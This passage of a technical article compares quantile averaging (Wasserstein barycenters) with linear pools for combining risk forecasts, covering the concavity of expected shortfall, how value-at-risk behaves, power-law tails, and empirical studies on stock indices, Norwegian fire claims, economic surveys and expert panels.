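where X follows F and (X − c)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds c, or zero if it doesn't. At the 99 percent level, this is like setting aside a reserve c and paying a penalty of 100 for every unit of loss that the reserve fails to cover. Raising c by a small amount costs that amount and reduces the expected excess by P(X > c) per unit. It is worth doing as long as P(X > c) is above 1 − α, so the best reserve is the VaR. At that point the formula gives VaR plus the average excess over VaR in the worst 1 − α of cases, which is ES. In the earlier table of losses of 0, 10, 50 and 100, the VaR at the 95 percent level was 10, and the formula gives 10 + (0.03 × 40 + 0.01 × 90) / 0.05 = 52, as before.

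For a fixed c, the expression in braces is linear in the distribution. Under the linear pool, the expected excess is the weighted average of the candidates' expected excesses. Writing E_j for an expectation under candidate j,

ES_α(linear pool) = min over c of Σ w_j { c + E_j(X − c)₊ / (1 − α) }.

The pool has to use one reserve c for all the candidates. If each candidate could have its own, the total could only fall, and it would fall to Σ w_j ES_α(F_j). This is the barycenter's ES, so

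ES_α(linear pool) ≥ ES_α(barycenter).

The two are equal when one value of c is best for every candidate, for example when all the candidates have the same VaR. *Large deviations for risk measures in finite mixture models* (2017) also points out this case.

This inequality means that ES is concave under mixtures. Tselishchev (2019), in *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall*, proves it by a different method and credits Pertaia and Uryasev with an earlier, shorter proof based on the minimum formula. Tselishchev also extends the result to spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of ES at different levels.

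Tselishchev's proof shows that the extra ES arises because the pool's worst 1 percent of cases need not contain the worst 1 percent of each candidate. For N(0, 1) and N(4, 1), almost all of the pool's worst 1 percent comes from N(4, 1). Since that candidate has half the weight, these cases are practically the same as its own worst 2 percent, where the average loss is 6.42.

The same ordering applies to insurance. Suppose a reinsurer pays the part of a loss above a deductible d. The expected payout is ∫ (Σ w_j Q_j(u) − d)₊ du under the barycenter and Σ w_j ∫ (Q_j(u) − d)₊ du under the linear pool. The barycenter's is never larger, because (x − d)₊ is convex. In the normal example with a deductible of 4, the expected payout is 0.0085 under the barycenter and 0.20 under the linear pool, so premiums proportional to it would differ by a factor of more than 20.

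The linear pool's ES can be higher than every candidate's. Suppose one model predicts a loss of 50 with certainty and another predicts a loss of 100 with probability 0.5 percent and no loss otherwise. Both have an ES of 50 at the 99 percent level, and so does their barycenter. The equally weighted linear pool gives a 0.25 percent chance of losing 100 and a 50 percent chance of losing 50. Its ES is (0.0025 × 100 + 0.0075 × 50) / 0.01 = 62.5.

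Combining forecasts can raise ES because mixing distributions adds a risk factor, while averaging random variables diversifies, as Acciaio and Svindland (2013) explain in *Are law-invariant risk functions concave on distributions?*. For example, an investor could put half of a sum in each of two funds, or toss a coin and put all of it in one. The linear pool corresponds to the coin toss. Tselishchev's result implies that the coin toss gives an ES at least as high as the average of the two funds' ES, while splitting the money gives an ES no higher than that average. The barycenter's ES is exactly the average, as if the investor split the money between two funds that always did well or badly together. This is not a reason to choose the lower figure when combining forecasts, because only one loss will occur and nobody can hold half of one forecast and half of another.

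### VaR can go either way

Suppose model A predicts that a portfolio never loses anything, and model B predicts a 1.5 percent chance of losing 100 and no loss otherwise. With equal weights, the barycenter gives a 1.5 percent chance of losing 50, and the linear pool gives a 0.75 percent chance of losing 100.

| Level | Barycenter's VaR | Linear pool's VaR | Barycenter's ES | Linear pool's ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
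| 98% | 0 | 0 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 99% | 50 | 0 | 50 | 75 |
| 99.5% | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

The linear pool has the lower VaR at the 99 percent level but the higher VaR at 99.5 percent. It is lower at 99 percent because the pool gives the loss of 100 a probability below 1 percent. The ES ranking never reverses, although the two figures are equal at 98 percent, where A and B both have a VaR of zero.

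*A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (2021) states the general result that, as a function of the probability model, ES is concave, while VaR is neither convex nor concave.

VaR does obey a weaker rule, in that the linear pool's VaR is never above the highest or below the lowest of the candidates' VaRs. At the highest VaR, every candidate's distribution function has reached α, so their weighted average has too, and the pool's VaR can't be higher. A similar argument gives the lower limit. *Quasi-convexity in mixtures for generalized rank-dependent functions* (2022) calls the upper limit quasi-convexity in mixtures and works out which other risk measures have it. ES does not, as the example with 62.5 shows.

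Continuous forecasts can reverse the order too. For N(0, 1) and N(0, 9) with equal weights, the barycenter is N(0, 4). At the 80 percent level, its VaR is 1.68, compared with 1.40 for the linear pool. The linear pool's VaR becomes the larger one just below the 90 percent level, and at 99 percent it is 6.16, compared with 4.65 for the barycenter. Taylor and Wang say that averaging probabilities leads to more extreme VaR and ES than averaging the VaR and ES forecasts. This is a theorem for ES, but for VaR it is only a tendency at high levels.

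### Power-law tails

Large insurance claims and market losses often follow an approximate power law far out in the tail. The probability of a loss above x is then close to (s/x)^a, where s sets the scale and a is the tail index. A smaller index means a heavier tail. With a = 3, doubling the size of the loss makes it eight times rarer. Setting (s/x)^a equal to a small probability p gives the quantile at level 1 − p:

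Q(1 − p) = s p^(−1/a).

Suppose one candidate has this tail and weight w, and the others have much thinner tails. Far enough out, the thinner-tailed candidates contribute negligibly to the barycenter's quantile, which is then about w s p^(−1/a), or w times the heavy-tailed candidate's quantile.

The linear pool instead multiplies the tail probability by w. Its probability of a loss above x is about w (s/x)^a = (w^(1/a) s/x)^a, a power law with the same index and scale w^(1/a) s, so the pool's extreme quantiles are w^(1/a) times the candidate's. With w = 0.25 and a = 3, the factor is 0.25 for the barycenter and 0.63 for the linear pool. The same factors apply to ES, because ES in a power-law tail is a/(a − 1) times VaR.

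Both methods therefore keep the heaviest tail's index, but they give very large losses quite different probabilities. If the heavy-tailed model has weight w = 1/4 and tail index a = 3, and it gives some very large loss a probability of 1 in 1,000, the linear pool multiplies that probability by w and gives 1 in 4,000. The barycenter multiplies it by w^a, which is 1/64, and gives about 1 in 64,000.

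These factors may apply only to very extreme losses. In the next table, one of four equally weighted candidates has an exact power-law tail with s = 1 and a = 3, and the other three are N(0, 1).

| Level | Power-law candidate's VaR | N(0, 1)'s VaR | Barycenter's VaR | Linear pool's VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.64 | 2.33 | 2.91 | 3.02 |
| 99.9% | 10.00 | 3.09 | 4.82 | 6.30 |
| 99.99% | 21.54 | 3.72 | 8.18 | 13.57 |

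The choice of method makes little difference here at the 99 percent level, which banks use for backtesting, but a large difference to an insurer preparing for a once-in-10,000-years loss.

If all the candidates have the same tail index a but different scales s_j, the barycenter's scale is Σ w_j s_j and the linear pool's is (Σ w_j s_j^a)^(1/a). The pool's scale is larger when a is above 1. When a is below 1, the barycenter's scale is larger, so it has the higher extreme quantiles. This doesn't contradict the ES inequality, because tails that heavy have infinite mean and ES.

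### One pessimistic model among many

If a model has weight w, raising its VaR or ES by one unit raises the barycenter's VaR or ES by w units, even when that model already forecasts much larger losses than all the others.

In the linear pool, if the pessimistic model's weight w is larger than the tail probability 1 − α, its predictions can fill the entire tail and determine both VaR and ES. If w is smaller, VaR depends mostly on the other models, but ES still includes the pessimistic model's losses, which make up a share w/(1 − α) of the tail.

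Suppose the pessimist issues N(10, 1), every other model issues N(0, 1), and all have equal weights. At the 97.5 percent level:

| Number of models | Barycenter's VaR | Linear pool's VaR | Barycenter's ES | Linear pool's ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.96 | 10.67 | 3.34 | 11.27 |
| 90 | 2.07 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 5.86 |

Among 10 models, the pessimist has a weight of 10 percent, so the linear pool's worst 2.5 percent is the pessimist's worst 25 percent. Among 90 models, its weight is 1.1 percent, which is less than 2.5 percent, so the linear pool's VaR stays at 2.20 however large the pessimist's predicted losses become. The barycenter's VaR keeps growing and overtakes the linear pool's when the pessimist's mean passes about 21. However, the linear pool's ES rises by 0.44 for each unit added to the pessimist's mean, 40 times as much as the barycenter's ES.

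So a single pessimistic model can barely change the linear pool's VaR and still dominate its ES. This is correct if each model's weight is the probability that it is right, because a 1.1 percent chance of disaster belongs in the average of the worst 2.5 percent of outcomes. But if the pessimistic model has a coding error, it makes the linear pool's ES badly wrong and the barycenter's only slightly wrong.

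Mao, Wang and Wu (2022), in *Model Aggregation for Risk Evaluation and Robust Optimization*, note that the Basel rules for market risk combine stressed scenarios by taking the worst case rather than an average. Under this approach, the most pessimistic model determines the figure, and adding another model can only raise the figure or leave it unchanged.

Mao and colleagues distinguish between taking the largest risk figure among the candidates and building one distribution that is at least as risky as every candidate. One such distribution takes the highest of the candidates' quantiles at every level. Its VaR equals the highest candidate VaR, but its ES can be higher than any candidate's. In the example where one model predicts a certain loss of 50 and the other a 0.5 percent chance of losing 100, both models have an ES of 50, while the distribution built from their highest quantiles has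 an ES of 75.

*Convex Risk Measures for the Aggregation of Multiple Information Sources* (2022) proposes a way to add caution to the barycenter itself. Its risk measure is the highest value, over all distributions, of the expected loss minus a penalty for being far from the candidates. The penalty is 1/(2γ) times the weighted sum of squared Wasserstein distances, less the smallest possible value of that sum. A larger γ allows more pessimistic distributions.

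When the candidates are forecasts of the loss itself, the penalty equals 1/(2γ) times the squared distance to the barycenter, by the identity that gave the barycenter formula. The best choice moves every quantile of the barycenter up by γ. This raises the expected loss by γ and incurs a penalty of γ/2, so the risk measure is the barycenter's mean plus γ/2. The added γ/2 is the same whether or not the candidates agree, which makes it a poor remedy for disagreement about the size of losses. The added amount can vary when the loss is a nonlinear function of the quantity being forecast.

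### When is the more cautious figure more accurate?

Choosing the wrong method for N(0, 1) and N(4, 1) raised the CRPS by 0.25 in either direction. For VaR at the 99 percent level, the increases in loss are far from equal, because the quantile loss at that level penalises a forecast that is too low 99 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount.

If the disagreement is only noise and losses follow N(2, 1), the barycenter's VaR of 4.33 is correct. Using the linear pool's 6.05 instead raises the expected quantile loss by 0.014. A bank that used 6.05 would hold too much capital, because losses would exceed it about once in 40,000 periods instead of once in 100.

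If one of the two forecasters is right and nobody can tell which, the linear pool's VaR is correct. If the barycenter's VaR is used instead, losses exceed it 19 percent of the time and the expected quantile loss rises by 0.107. That increase is nearly eight times the one from the opposite mistake, using the pool's VaR when the disagreement is noise. The barycenter's VaR is therefore the better choice only for someone who is at least 89 percent sure that the disagreement is noise.

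This result depends on how far apart the two forecasts are, and it doesn't mean the higher figure is better in general. In the earlier example of two forecasters who each see half of the information, the barycenter's variance was 2 when it should have been 1.5. Its 99 percent VaR was therefore 3.29 above its mean, when the correct figure was 2.85. The linear pool usually gives an even higher VaR, which makes the error larger.

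More caution improves accuracy when the candidates understate risk. Taylor and Wang infer that their 90 methods tended to understate it, because combinations with more extreme figures scored better than the simple average. One of those combinations discarded some of the lowest loss figures and averaged the rest, so a forecaster can be more cautious without averaging probabilities.

### Weights that fit the middle and miss the tail

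Weights that bring the barycenter as close as possible to a whole distribution can still give a poor VaR. In the earlier example with candidates N(−1, 1) and N(3, 4) and target N(0, 4), the best weight on the first candidate was 0.706. At the 99 percent level, the results are:

| Weight on N(−1, 1) | Squared distance from the target | VaR | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.706 (closest fit) | 0.53 | 3.19 | 3.63 |
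| 0.5 (equal weights) | 1.25 | 4.49 | 5.00 |
| 0.45 | 1.64 | 4.81 | 5.33 |
| Target | 0 | 4.65 | 5.33 |

The closest-fitting barycenter is much less accurate in the tail than the equally weighted one. Losses would exceed its VaR 5.6 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. The distance counts errors at all probability levels, so minimising it gave a nearly correct mean but too little spread. The equally weighted barycenter comes close to the correct VaR only because its mean is 1 too high, which offsets most of the missing spread.

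Androulakis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in the 2025 version of their paper. They say they designed their procedure to capture the whole distribution, not just the right tail, and suggest developing local schemes for the tail.

The linear pool has a similar problem. Pertaia and Uryasev (2019), in *Fitting heavy-tailed mixture models with CVaR constraints*, observe that standard methods for fitting mixtures mostly follow the observations in the centre. To make the fitted tail at least as heavy as the data's, they constrain ES, which they call CVaR. Since the linear pool's ES is concave in the weights, the weights that meet a minimum ES form a convex set, which keeps the fitting problem manageable.

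The constraint is even simpler for the barycenter because its ES is linear in the weights. Requiring Σ w_j ES_α(F_j) to be at least t adds one linear condition to the quadratic program for the weights. In the example, the candidates have ES of 1.67 and 8.33 at the 99 percent level. For the barycenter to match the target's ES of 5.33, the weight on the first candidate can be at most 0.45, which gives the third row of the table. The mean is then 1.2 too high, so correcting the ES makes the forecast of ordinary outcomes worse.

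In practice, the minimum ES also has to be estimated from data. Ten years of daily losses contain only about 25 days in the worst 1 percent, so one or two crises can largely determine both the estimated ES and any weights fitted only to the tail.

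## How well has it estimated financial and insurance losses?

For daily stock-market losses, averaging many models' VaR and ES has clearly beaten a simple benchmark and, in one test, beat 16 of the 20 models being averaged. An equally weighted linear pool has often done slightly better. With only a few models, good weights mattered more than the choice between these two methods. The evidence on insurance is much weaker. The main study, of Norwegian fire claims, missed the years with the most extreme losses and compared the barycenter only with a variant of itself.

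### Scoring VaR and ES together

The quantile loss is a proper score for VaR, but no proper score exists for ES alone. In an earlier example, two models each had an ES of 50, but their equally weighted mixture had an ES of 62.5. If a proper score for ES existed, reporting 50 would have the lowest expected penalty under either model. The expected penalty under the mixture is the average of the expected penalties under the two models, so reporting 50 would also minimize it, even though the mixture's ES is 62.5.

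Fissler and Ziegel showed in 2016 that proper scores do exist for VaR and ES reported as a pair. For a VaR forecast V, an ES forecast E and a loss y, a common choice is

S(V, E, y) = log E + (1/E) × [V + (y − V)₊ / (1 − α)].

The expression in square brackets comes from the formula that writes ES as a minimum, so its expected value is lowest at the true VaR, where it equals the true ES. Substituting the true VaR leaves log E + ES/E, which is lowest when E equals the true ES. So forecasting the true VaR and ES gives the best expected score.

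The score penalizes underestimating risk more than overestimating it. If losses follow N(0, 1), the correct VaR and ES at the 97.5 percent level are 1.96 and 2.34, and their expected score is 1.85. Underestimating both by 20 percent raises the expected score by 0.15, compared with 0.07 for overestimating both by 20 percent.

### Ninety methods and six stock indices

Taylor and Wang used this score to combine forecasts of the next day's loss on six stock indices: the AORD in Australia, the DAX, the FTSE 100, the Hang Seng, the Nikkei and the S&P 500. They forecast VaR and ES for the worst 2.5 percent of returns, which is the 97.5 percent level for losses. Each index had 5,400 days of data ending in May 2022, and they used the last 1,800 days for testing.

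Nine of the 90 methods are simple ones, such as historical simulation, which estimates VaR and ES from a window of recent returns. Another 54 are versions of GARCH, a model in which tomorrow's variance depends on today's variance and the size of today's price movement. The other 27 model VaR directly or through a related measure.

Taylor and Wang's "simple average" weights every method equally for both VaR and ES, so it gives the same VaR and ES as the equally weighted barycenter, although they don't call it a barycenter. Their "probability average" is the equally weighted linear pool.

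They also tested two weighting methods that Taylor had proposed in 2020. Relative-score weighting applies the exponential rule from online updating to the joint score, which gives candidate j the weight

w_j = exp(−λ S_j) / Σ_k exp(−λ S_k),

where S_j is the candidate's total past score. At λ = 0 the weights are equal, and a very large λ puts everything on the candidate with the best record. If two candidates have totals of 3,200 and 3,210 and λ is 0.1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The only number to fit is λ. Because VaR and ES share the same weights, the result is still a barycenter's VaR and ES.

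Minimum-score weighting chooses the weights that would have given the combination the best past score. This is the method mentioned earlier that weights VaR and the gap between VaR and ES separately, so it generally doesn't give a barycenter. Combining 90 candidates requires estimating 178 free weights, compared with ten for six candidates.

The table shows skill, the percentage by which a method's average score beats that of historical simulation over 250 days. Taylor and Wang averaged skill over the six indices and five scores, four of which evaluate VaR and ES jointly. They also built three smaller pools from the original 90.

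| Method | 90 candidates | 27 | 14 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted barycenter | 14.1 | 13.8 | 14.0 | 13.6 |
| Equally weighted linear pool | 14.4 | 14.1 | 14.2 | 13.8 |
| Barycenter with relative-score weights | 14.4 | 14.3 | 14.6 | 14.7 |
| Minimum score | 14.5 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Candidate with the best recent score | 13.5 | 13.7 | 14.3 | 14.5 |

A skill of 14 doesn't mean that the errors were 14 percent smaller, because the percentage can depend on the units. With the score above, measuring returns in different units adds the same constant to every forecast's score, which changes the percentages but not how the forecasts rank.

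With 90 candidates, the linear pool beat the equally weighted barycenter on all five scores, but its average score was only about a third of a percent better. The linear pool also had the best average rank of the 20 methods, 6.1 versus 9.2 for the barycenter.

Taylor and Wang checked whether such differences could be due to chance by computing model confidence sets. Each set is a group of methods chosen to include the best one with a stated probability, here 75 percent. There were 30 sets, one for each combination of six indices and five scores. The equally weighted barycenter was in 27 of them and the linear pool in 24, so the linear pool's lead in skill is not strong evidence that it is the better method for these data.

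The linear pool probably leads mostly because it gives higher loss figures, which offset the 90 methods' tendency to understate risk. With 90 candidates, the combination that drops some of the lowest figures before averaging had a skill of 14.3, nearly the same as the linear pool's.

### Did the losses exceed VaR as often as they should?

At the 97.5 percent level, losses should exceed VaR on about 45 of 1,800 days, and those days should not cluster. Taylor and Wang ran one test of the number of these days, two of both their number and timing, and one of whether losses beyond VaR were as large on average as the ES forecasts implied. With six indices, that makes 24 tests for each method.

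For the equally weighted barycenter with 90 candidates, three of the 24 tests rejected calibration at the 5 percent level, and all three were tests of timing. The relative-score barycenter had the same three rejections. The linear pool and the minimum-score method had none.

This is weak evidence for the linear pool. A perfectly calibrated method would fail one or two of 24 such tests by chance. The tests also have limited power. The test of the number of exceedances accepts any count from 33 to 58, so a VaR would still pass if losses exceeded it on 3.2 percent of days.

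### How fair was the test of the linear pool?

For 67 of the 90 methods, the linear pool used skewed Student t distributions that Taylor and Wang inferred from VaR and ES by searching a grid of six million possibilities. These distributions have three adjustable parameters, so VaR and ES alone don't determine them. When several distributions matched, Taylor and Wang chose the least skewed.

This choice can affect the linear pool. Suppose a cautious candidate has a VaR of 4 and the pooled VaR is 3. The pool then depends on the probability it gives to losses above 3, which the candidate's reported VaR and ES do not determine. The linear pool's results are therefore partly a test of the skewed t assumption. In the smallest pool, three of the six distributions came from this search. The barycenter avoids the problem because its VaR and ES are exactly the averages of the candidates' values.

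Taylor and Wang also tested the linear pool only with equal weights, so their results don't show whether a linear pool with fitted weights would have beaten the barycenter with relative-score weights.

### Smaller pools and shorter histories

Equal weights did worse in the smallest pool, while fitted weights did better, probably because of the mix of candidates. Two of the six are basic benchmarks (historical simulation and an exponentially weighted variance with a normal distribution), and equal weighting gives them a third of the total weight. In the pool of 90 methods, the nine simplest together get a tenth.

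With six candidates, switching from the equally weighted barycenter to the linear pool added 0.2 points of skill, while switching to relative-score weights added 1.1. Even using only the candidate with the best recent score beat both equally weighted combinations, which suggests that equal weighting is risky when combining a few forecasts of very uneven quality.

The small pools may have benefited from some hindsight. Taylor and Wang used their judgement to choose diverse methods they expected to be accurate, and they dropped some GARCH models partly because these were less accurate than similar ones.

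They then repeated the study with 900 days of data for fitting instead of 1,800, using the same test days and benchmark:

| Method | 90 candidates | 27 | 14 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted barycenter | 15.0 | 15.5 | 15.7 | 15.2 |
| Equally weighted linear pool | 16.0 | 15.5 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Barycenter with relative-score weights | 15.7 | 16.7 | 16.9 | 17.4 |
| Minimum score | 15.7 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 17.3 |
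| Candidate with the best recent score | 14.9 | 16.1 | 16.8 | 17.1 |

With 90 candidates, the linear pool now leads the equally weighted barycenter by a full point. The two tie with 27 candidates, the barycenter leads with 14, and the linear pool leads slightly with six. The barycenter has the better average rank in all three smaller sets of candidates. Which method does better therefore depends on the candidates and on how much history they use, so citing only the 90-candidate result would be misleading.

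Relative-score weighting matched or beat minimum-score weighting in every pool this time. With half as much data, relative-score weighting has an advantage because it fits only one number, while minimum-score weighting fits up to 178. A barycenter therefore produced the best result in the table, 17.4.

Every combination improved with the shorter history. Taylor and Wang shortened the data for both the candidate models and the weights, so the improvement could come from more up-to-date models, weights or both.

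### Other tests on market losses

In *Adaptively Weighted Combinations of Tail-Risk Forecasts*, Amendola, Candila and colleagues ran a similar test on the S&P 500 with 20 models over 1,350 days, from January 2017 to May 2022. They also forecast VaR and ES at the 97.5 percent level. The equal-weight average of all 20 models had a joint score of −3.649 (lower is better). Three of the individual models scored better, one tied and 16 scored worse.

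Losses exceeded the average's VaR on 42 days, compared with about 34 expected. This again suggests that the average slightly understated risk, although it passed all the calibration tests. Taking the median of the VaR and ES figures gave almost the same score, −3.648, but the median failed two of the tests.

Amendola and colleagues improved on the plain average by dropping weak models. Every 25 days they computed a model confidence set from the previous 1,000 days and averaged only its members, with equal weights. This gave a score of −3.704, or −3.712 when the selection gave more weight to recent days. In terms of VaR and ES, both versions are still equally weighted barycenters, but of fewer models. Five of the original 20 models were versions of historical simulation with worse scores, between −2.80 and −3.14, so leaving models out could improve the average considerably.

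The best single model scored −3.750, better than any combination. But no model stayed in the confidence set throughout, so it would have been hard to pick the best model in advance. The study did not test a linear pool.

Averaging can also help when the candidates are versions of one model. Liu and Luger (2026), in *Quantile-based modeling of scale dynamics in financial returns*, simulated returns from a known process, which let them measure errors against the true VaR and ES. Their model measures the spread of returns using a probability level that the user chooses. Averaging the forecasts from five levels tended to give smaller errors than using any single level, especially with only 250 days of data. Taking the median of the five forecasts usually helped slightly less. The versions share a model and a data set, so much of their disagreement is estimation noise, which is the kind of disagreement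 quantile averaging handles best.

*Modelling uncertainty in financial tail risk* (2021) combines quantile forecasts at a grid of levels and calculates expected shortfall (ES) from the combined quantiles. It reports better forecasts than the simple average and every individual model, with the clearest gains for ES.

More elaborate ways of choosing weights don't always produce a clear improvement. *When Does Learning Improve Correlation Mixtures for Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall?* (He and Rachev, 2026) tested four portfolios of exchange-traded funds over 3,772 days, from 2011 to 2025. It combined two estimates of the correlations between the funds, one that weights all recent days equally and one that gives the latest days more weight. A machine-learning model chose how to weight the two estimates based on market conditions, but its improvement over a fixed half-and-half mixture was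 statistically inconclusive.

The mixture averages the variances of the two forecasts, whereas their barycenter would average the standard deviations. The difference is small, so the result is relevant to barycenters too. For standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, the mixture's is 1.27 and the barycenter's is 1.25, and VaR and ES differ in the same proportion.

He and Rachev also prove that the expected difference between two candidates' scores is not enough to determine the best weight for their mixture. Two loss distributions can have the same pair of candidate forecasts and the same expected difference in score, yet different best weights. Their weighting rule is a two-candidate version of the exponential formula behind relative-score weights. In their simulations, it fell well short of the best weight even when it used the exact expected difference in score.

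Taylor and Wang's good results with relative-score weights are consistent with this, because a rule that fails to find the best weights can still do better than equal weights, particularly when some candidates are plainly bad.

### Norwegian fire claims

Insurance claims are a harder test because a single fire can cost more than hundreds of ordinary ones combined. The July 2025 version of the paper by Androulakis and colleagues used Norwegian fire claims from 1972 to 1992. Each year's claims form one distribution, with 97 claims in 1972 and 827 in 1988. The study used the first five years as the initial candidates and the remaining 16 for testing.

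To forecast 1978, for example, the method first finds the weights on 1972 to 1976 that bring their barycenter closest to the claims of 1977. Because 1977 has no weight yet, the method gives it a chosen weight δ and multiplies the others by 1 − δ. The fitted weight on 1975 was 0.39, so with δ = 0.3 it would fall to 0.27. The forecast for 1978 is the barycenter of all six years under these new weights, plus a correction for bias.

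Androulakis and colleagues suggest basing the correction on a weighted moving average of past errors. The correction adds the same amount to every quantile, so it can fix a mean that is too low but does little for a tail that is too thin, where the error grows with the size of the loss.

The paper reports that the one-year-ahead forecasts followed the trend in the upper tail remarkably well. The plain barycenter tended to underestimate expected shortfall (ES). A version with an elastic net penalty was closer in almost every year, but the earlier problems with the penalty algorithm make that comparison hard to interpret. Both versions did badly in 1986 and 1988, when the claims were very different from those of earlier years.

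The biggest claim in 1988 was 465,365 in the data set's units, against an average of 3,176. It made up 18 percent of the total cost of that year's 827 claims. It added about 56,000 to the year's ES at the 99 percent level, because that ES averages only about eight claims.

A barycenter of past years' actual claims could not have predicted this, because its highest possible claim is the weighted average of the candidates' highest claims. With the plain barycenter's published weights, that average is about 60,500 for the years before 1987, and the highest claim in 1987 was 44,926. Without the bias correction, the forecast for 1988 therefore gave no probability to claims above about 60,500, whatever the value of δ. A correction large enough to change this would have made the forecast of ordinary claims absurd.

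The same calculation for 1986 gives a limit somewhere between about 62,000 and 135,000, depending on δ. The largest claim that year was 188,270.

A linear pool would have been an obvious benchmark. The simplest version combines all 5,769 claims from 1972 to 1987, which weights each year by its number of claims. At least four of those claims exceeded 100,000, so with 827 new claims in 1988, the pool would have given at least a 44 percent chance of one or more above that amount. But it would have ruled out a claim of 465,365, because the largest earlier claim was 196,359. Allowing for such a loss requires a fitted tail, such as a power law, that extends beyond the data.

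Androulakis and colleagues tested neither this pool nor an equally weighted barycenter. They present the one-year-ahead ES results in graphs, without a table of errors. Comparing forecast and realised ES is also a noisy test when the realised figure depends on a few claims, because even a forecast that estimates the risk correctly can be far from that figure. Applying the joint score to every claim would have used the data better.

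The fitted weights also changed a lot from year to year. For example, the year 1977 had a weight of 0.43 in the barycenter fitted to 1981 and zero in the one fitted to 1982. Some of this change may be harmless, because shifting weight between similar years can leave the barycenter almost the same. But the forecast relies on last year's weights still being suitable this year, and the paper doesn't test that separately.

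Claims with such heavy tails may not have even the finite variance that the revised consistency theorem requires. Their yearly standard deviation ranged from 2,157 in 1979 to 17,677 in 1988. The 2-Wasserstein distance also squares the gaps between forecast and actual claims, which gives extreme claims more weight. In 1988, the gap between the largest claim and the forecast's limit of about 60,500 would alone have put the distance at around 14,000, even if the forecast had matched every other claim exactly.

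The May 2026 revision by Androulakis and colleagues replaced the fire claims with the Greek temperature data. In its graphs of the 95 and 99 percent quantiles, fitted weights again beat equal ones. But daily maximum temperatures have much lighter tails than fire losses, so this result is little evidence of how the method would perform for an insurer.

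## Has it forecast better than linear pools in practice?

The results are mixed. Quantile averaging beat the linear pool on a survey of economic forecasters, did about as well on European weather three to four weeks ahead, and did much worse in 49 studies of expert judgment. For ensembles of neural networks, which method did better depended largely on how overconfident the individual networks were.

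### Economic forecasts

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* compares equally weighted quantile averages and linear pools of growth and inflation forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The quantile average did better both when the linear pool was too wide and when it was too narrow.

The result is unsurprising when the pool is too wide. When the pool is too narrow, the quantile average's gain must come from a better shape, as in the earlier example with outcomes from N(0, 6), where the gain was under one percent.

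The two methods may also give very similar forecasts in surveys like this one. In the inflation survey described at the start, disagreement between forecasters made up only about a tenth of the pooled variance when inflation was at its target. If the forecasts have the same shape and spread, the linear pool's standard deviation is then only about 5 percent larger than the barycenter's, so neither method can forecast much better than the other.

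Busetti (2014), in *Quantile aggregation of density forecasts*, ran simulations that also included the logarithmic pool, which raises each candidate's density to the power of its weight, multiplies the results and rescales the product to integrate to one. Busetti found that quantile averaging falls between the linear and logarithmic pools. For N(0, 1) and N(0, 9) with equal weights, for example, the variance is 5 under the linear pool, 4 under quantile averaging and 1.8 under the logarithmic pool.

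In Busetti's simulations, the methods differed most when the candidate forecasts were biased, and in those cases quantile averaging seemed preferable overall. It was particularly useful when the forecasts' centres were far apart. The choice of weights also had an important effect on how well each method did.

Quantile averaging doesn't remove bias any better than the linear pool, because the two have the same mean. Its advantage is that it doesn't widen the combined forecast when the individual forecasts have opposite biases, as in the earlier example of N(0, 1) and N(4, 1) with outcomes from N(2, 1).

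If the candidates are biased in the same direction, the linear pool can instead score better. Suppose the candidates are N(1, 1) and N(3, 1) and outcomes follow N(0, 1). The barycenter has an expected CRPS of 1.54 and the linear pool has 1.40. Both have the same wrong mean, but the pool's extra width reduces the penalty for it. In this example, the pool scores better when the average of the two candidate means is more than about 0.7 from the true mean. Busetti's finding about biased forecasts is therefore most useful when the biases are expected to offset each other.

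### Forty-nine panels of experts

Cooke compared the methods on 49 expert-judgment studies from 2006 onward, which involved 530 experts. The topics included volcanic eruptions, ice sheets, public health and oil. Besides the questions of interest, each panel answered 7 to 21 calibration questions from its field, to which the researchers knew or later learned the answers.

The experts typically stated their 5, 50 and 95 percent quantiles for each question. If a forecaster is calibrated, about 5 percent of the true values should fall below the lowest quantile, 45 percent in each of the two middle ranges and 5 percent above the highest. Cooke's measure of statistical accuracy is the p-value of a test that compares the observed shares with these expected ones. For example, a forecaster whose 90 percent intervals miss four of ten true values, two on each side, can get a p-value of 0.10. With five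 misses, the p-value can fall to 0.01.

Cooke also measured informativeness, which is higher for more concentrated forecasts, and multiplied the two measures to get a combined score. The comparison included an equally weighted linear pool and one that gives more weight to experts who did well on the calibration questions.

| | Linear pool, equal weights | Linear pool, performance weights | Quantile average, equal weights |
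|---|---|---|---|
| Studies that reject calibration at the 5% level | 2 | 3 | 28 |
| Studies that reject it at the 0.1% level | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Average p-value | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Average informativeness | 0.49 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Average combined score | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Studies with the best combined score | 5 | 40 | 4 |

A calibrated method would fail at the 5 percent level in two or three of 49 studies by chance, so 28 failures are strong evidence that the quantile average is miscalibrated. The 15 rejections at the 0.1 percent level are especially striking because tests on so few questions have little power.

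Of the two equally weighted methods, the linear pool had the higher combined score in 33 studies and the quantile average in 15, with one too close to call. Their average combined scores are still close, at 0.15 and 0.14, because the quantile average did extremely well in a few studies. The quantile average was also the more statistically accurate of the two in 11 studies.

The performance-weighted pool was about as concentrated as the quantile average but far better calibrated. Part of its advantage comes from setting and testing the weights on the same questions. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two equally weighted methods.

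The experts were poorly calibrated. Only 140 of the 530 (26 percent) would have passed the test at the 5 percent level. The linear pool's extra spread probably helped offset their overconfidence.

Cooke looked for a way to predict when the quantile average would be inaccurate and found no reliable one. The quantile average's accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.15 with the number of calibration questions, −0.09 with the number of experts and −0.25 with the informativeness of the most informative expert. With 49 studies, none of these correlations differs significantly from zero at the 5 percent level.

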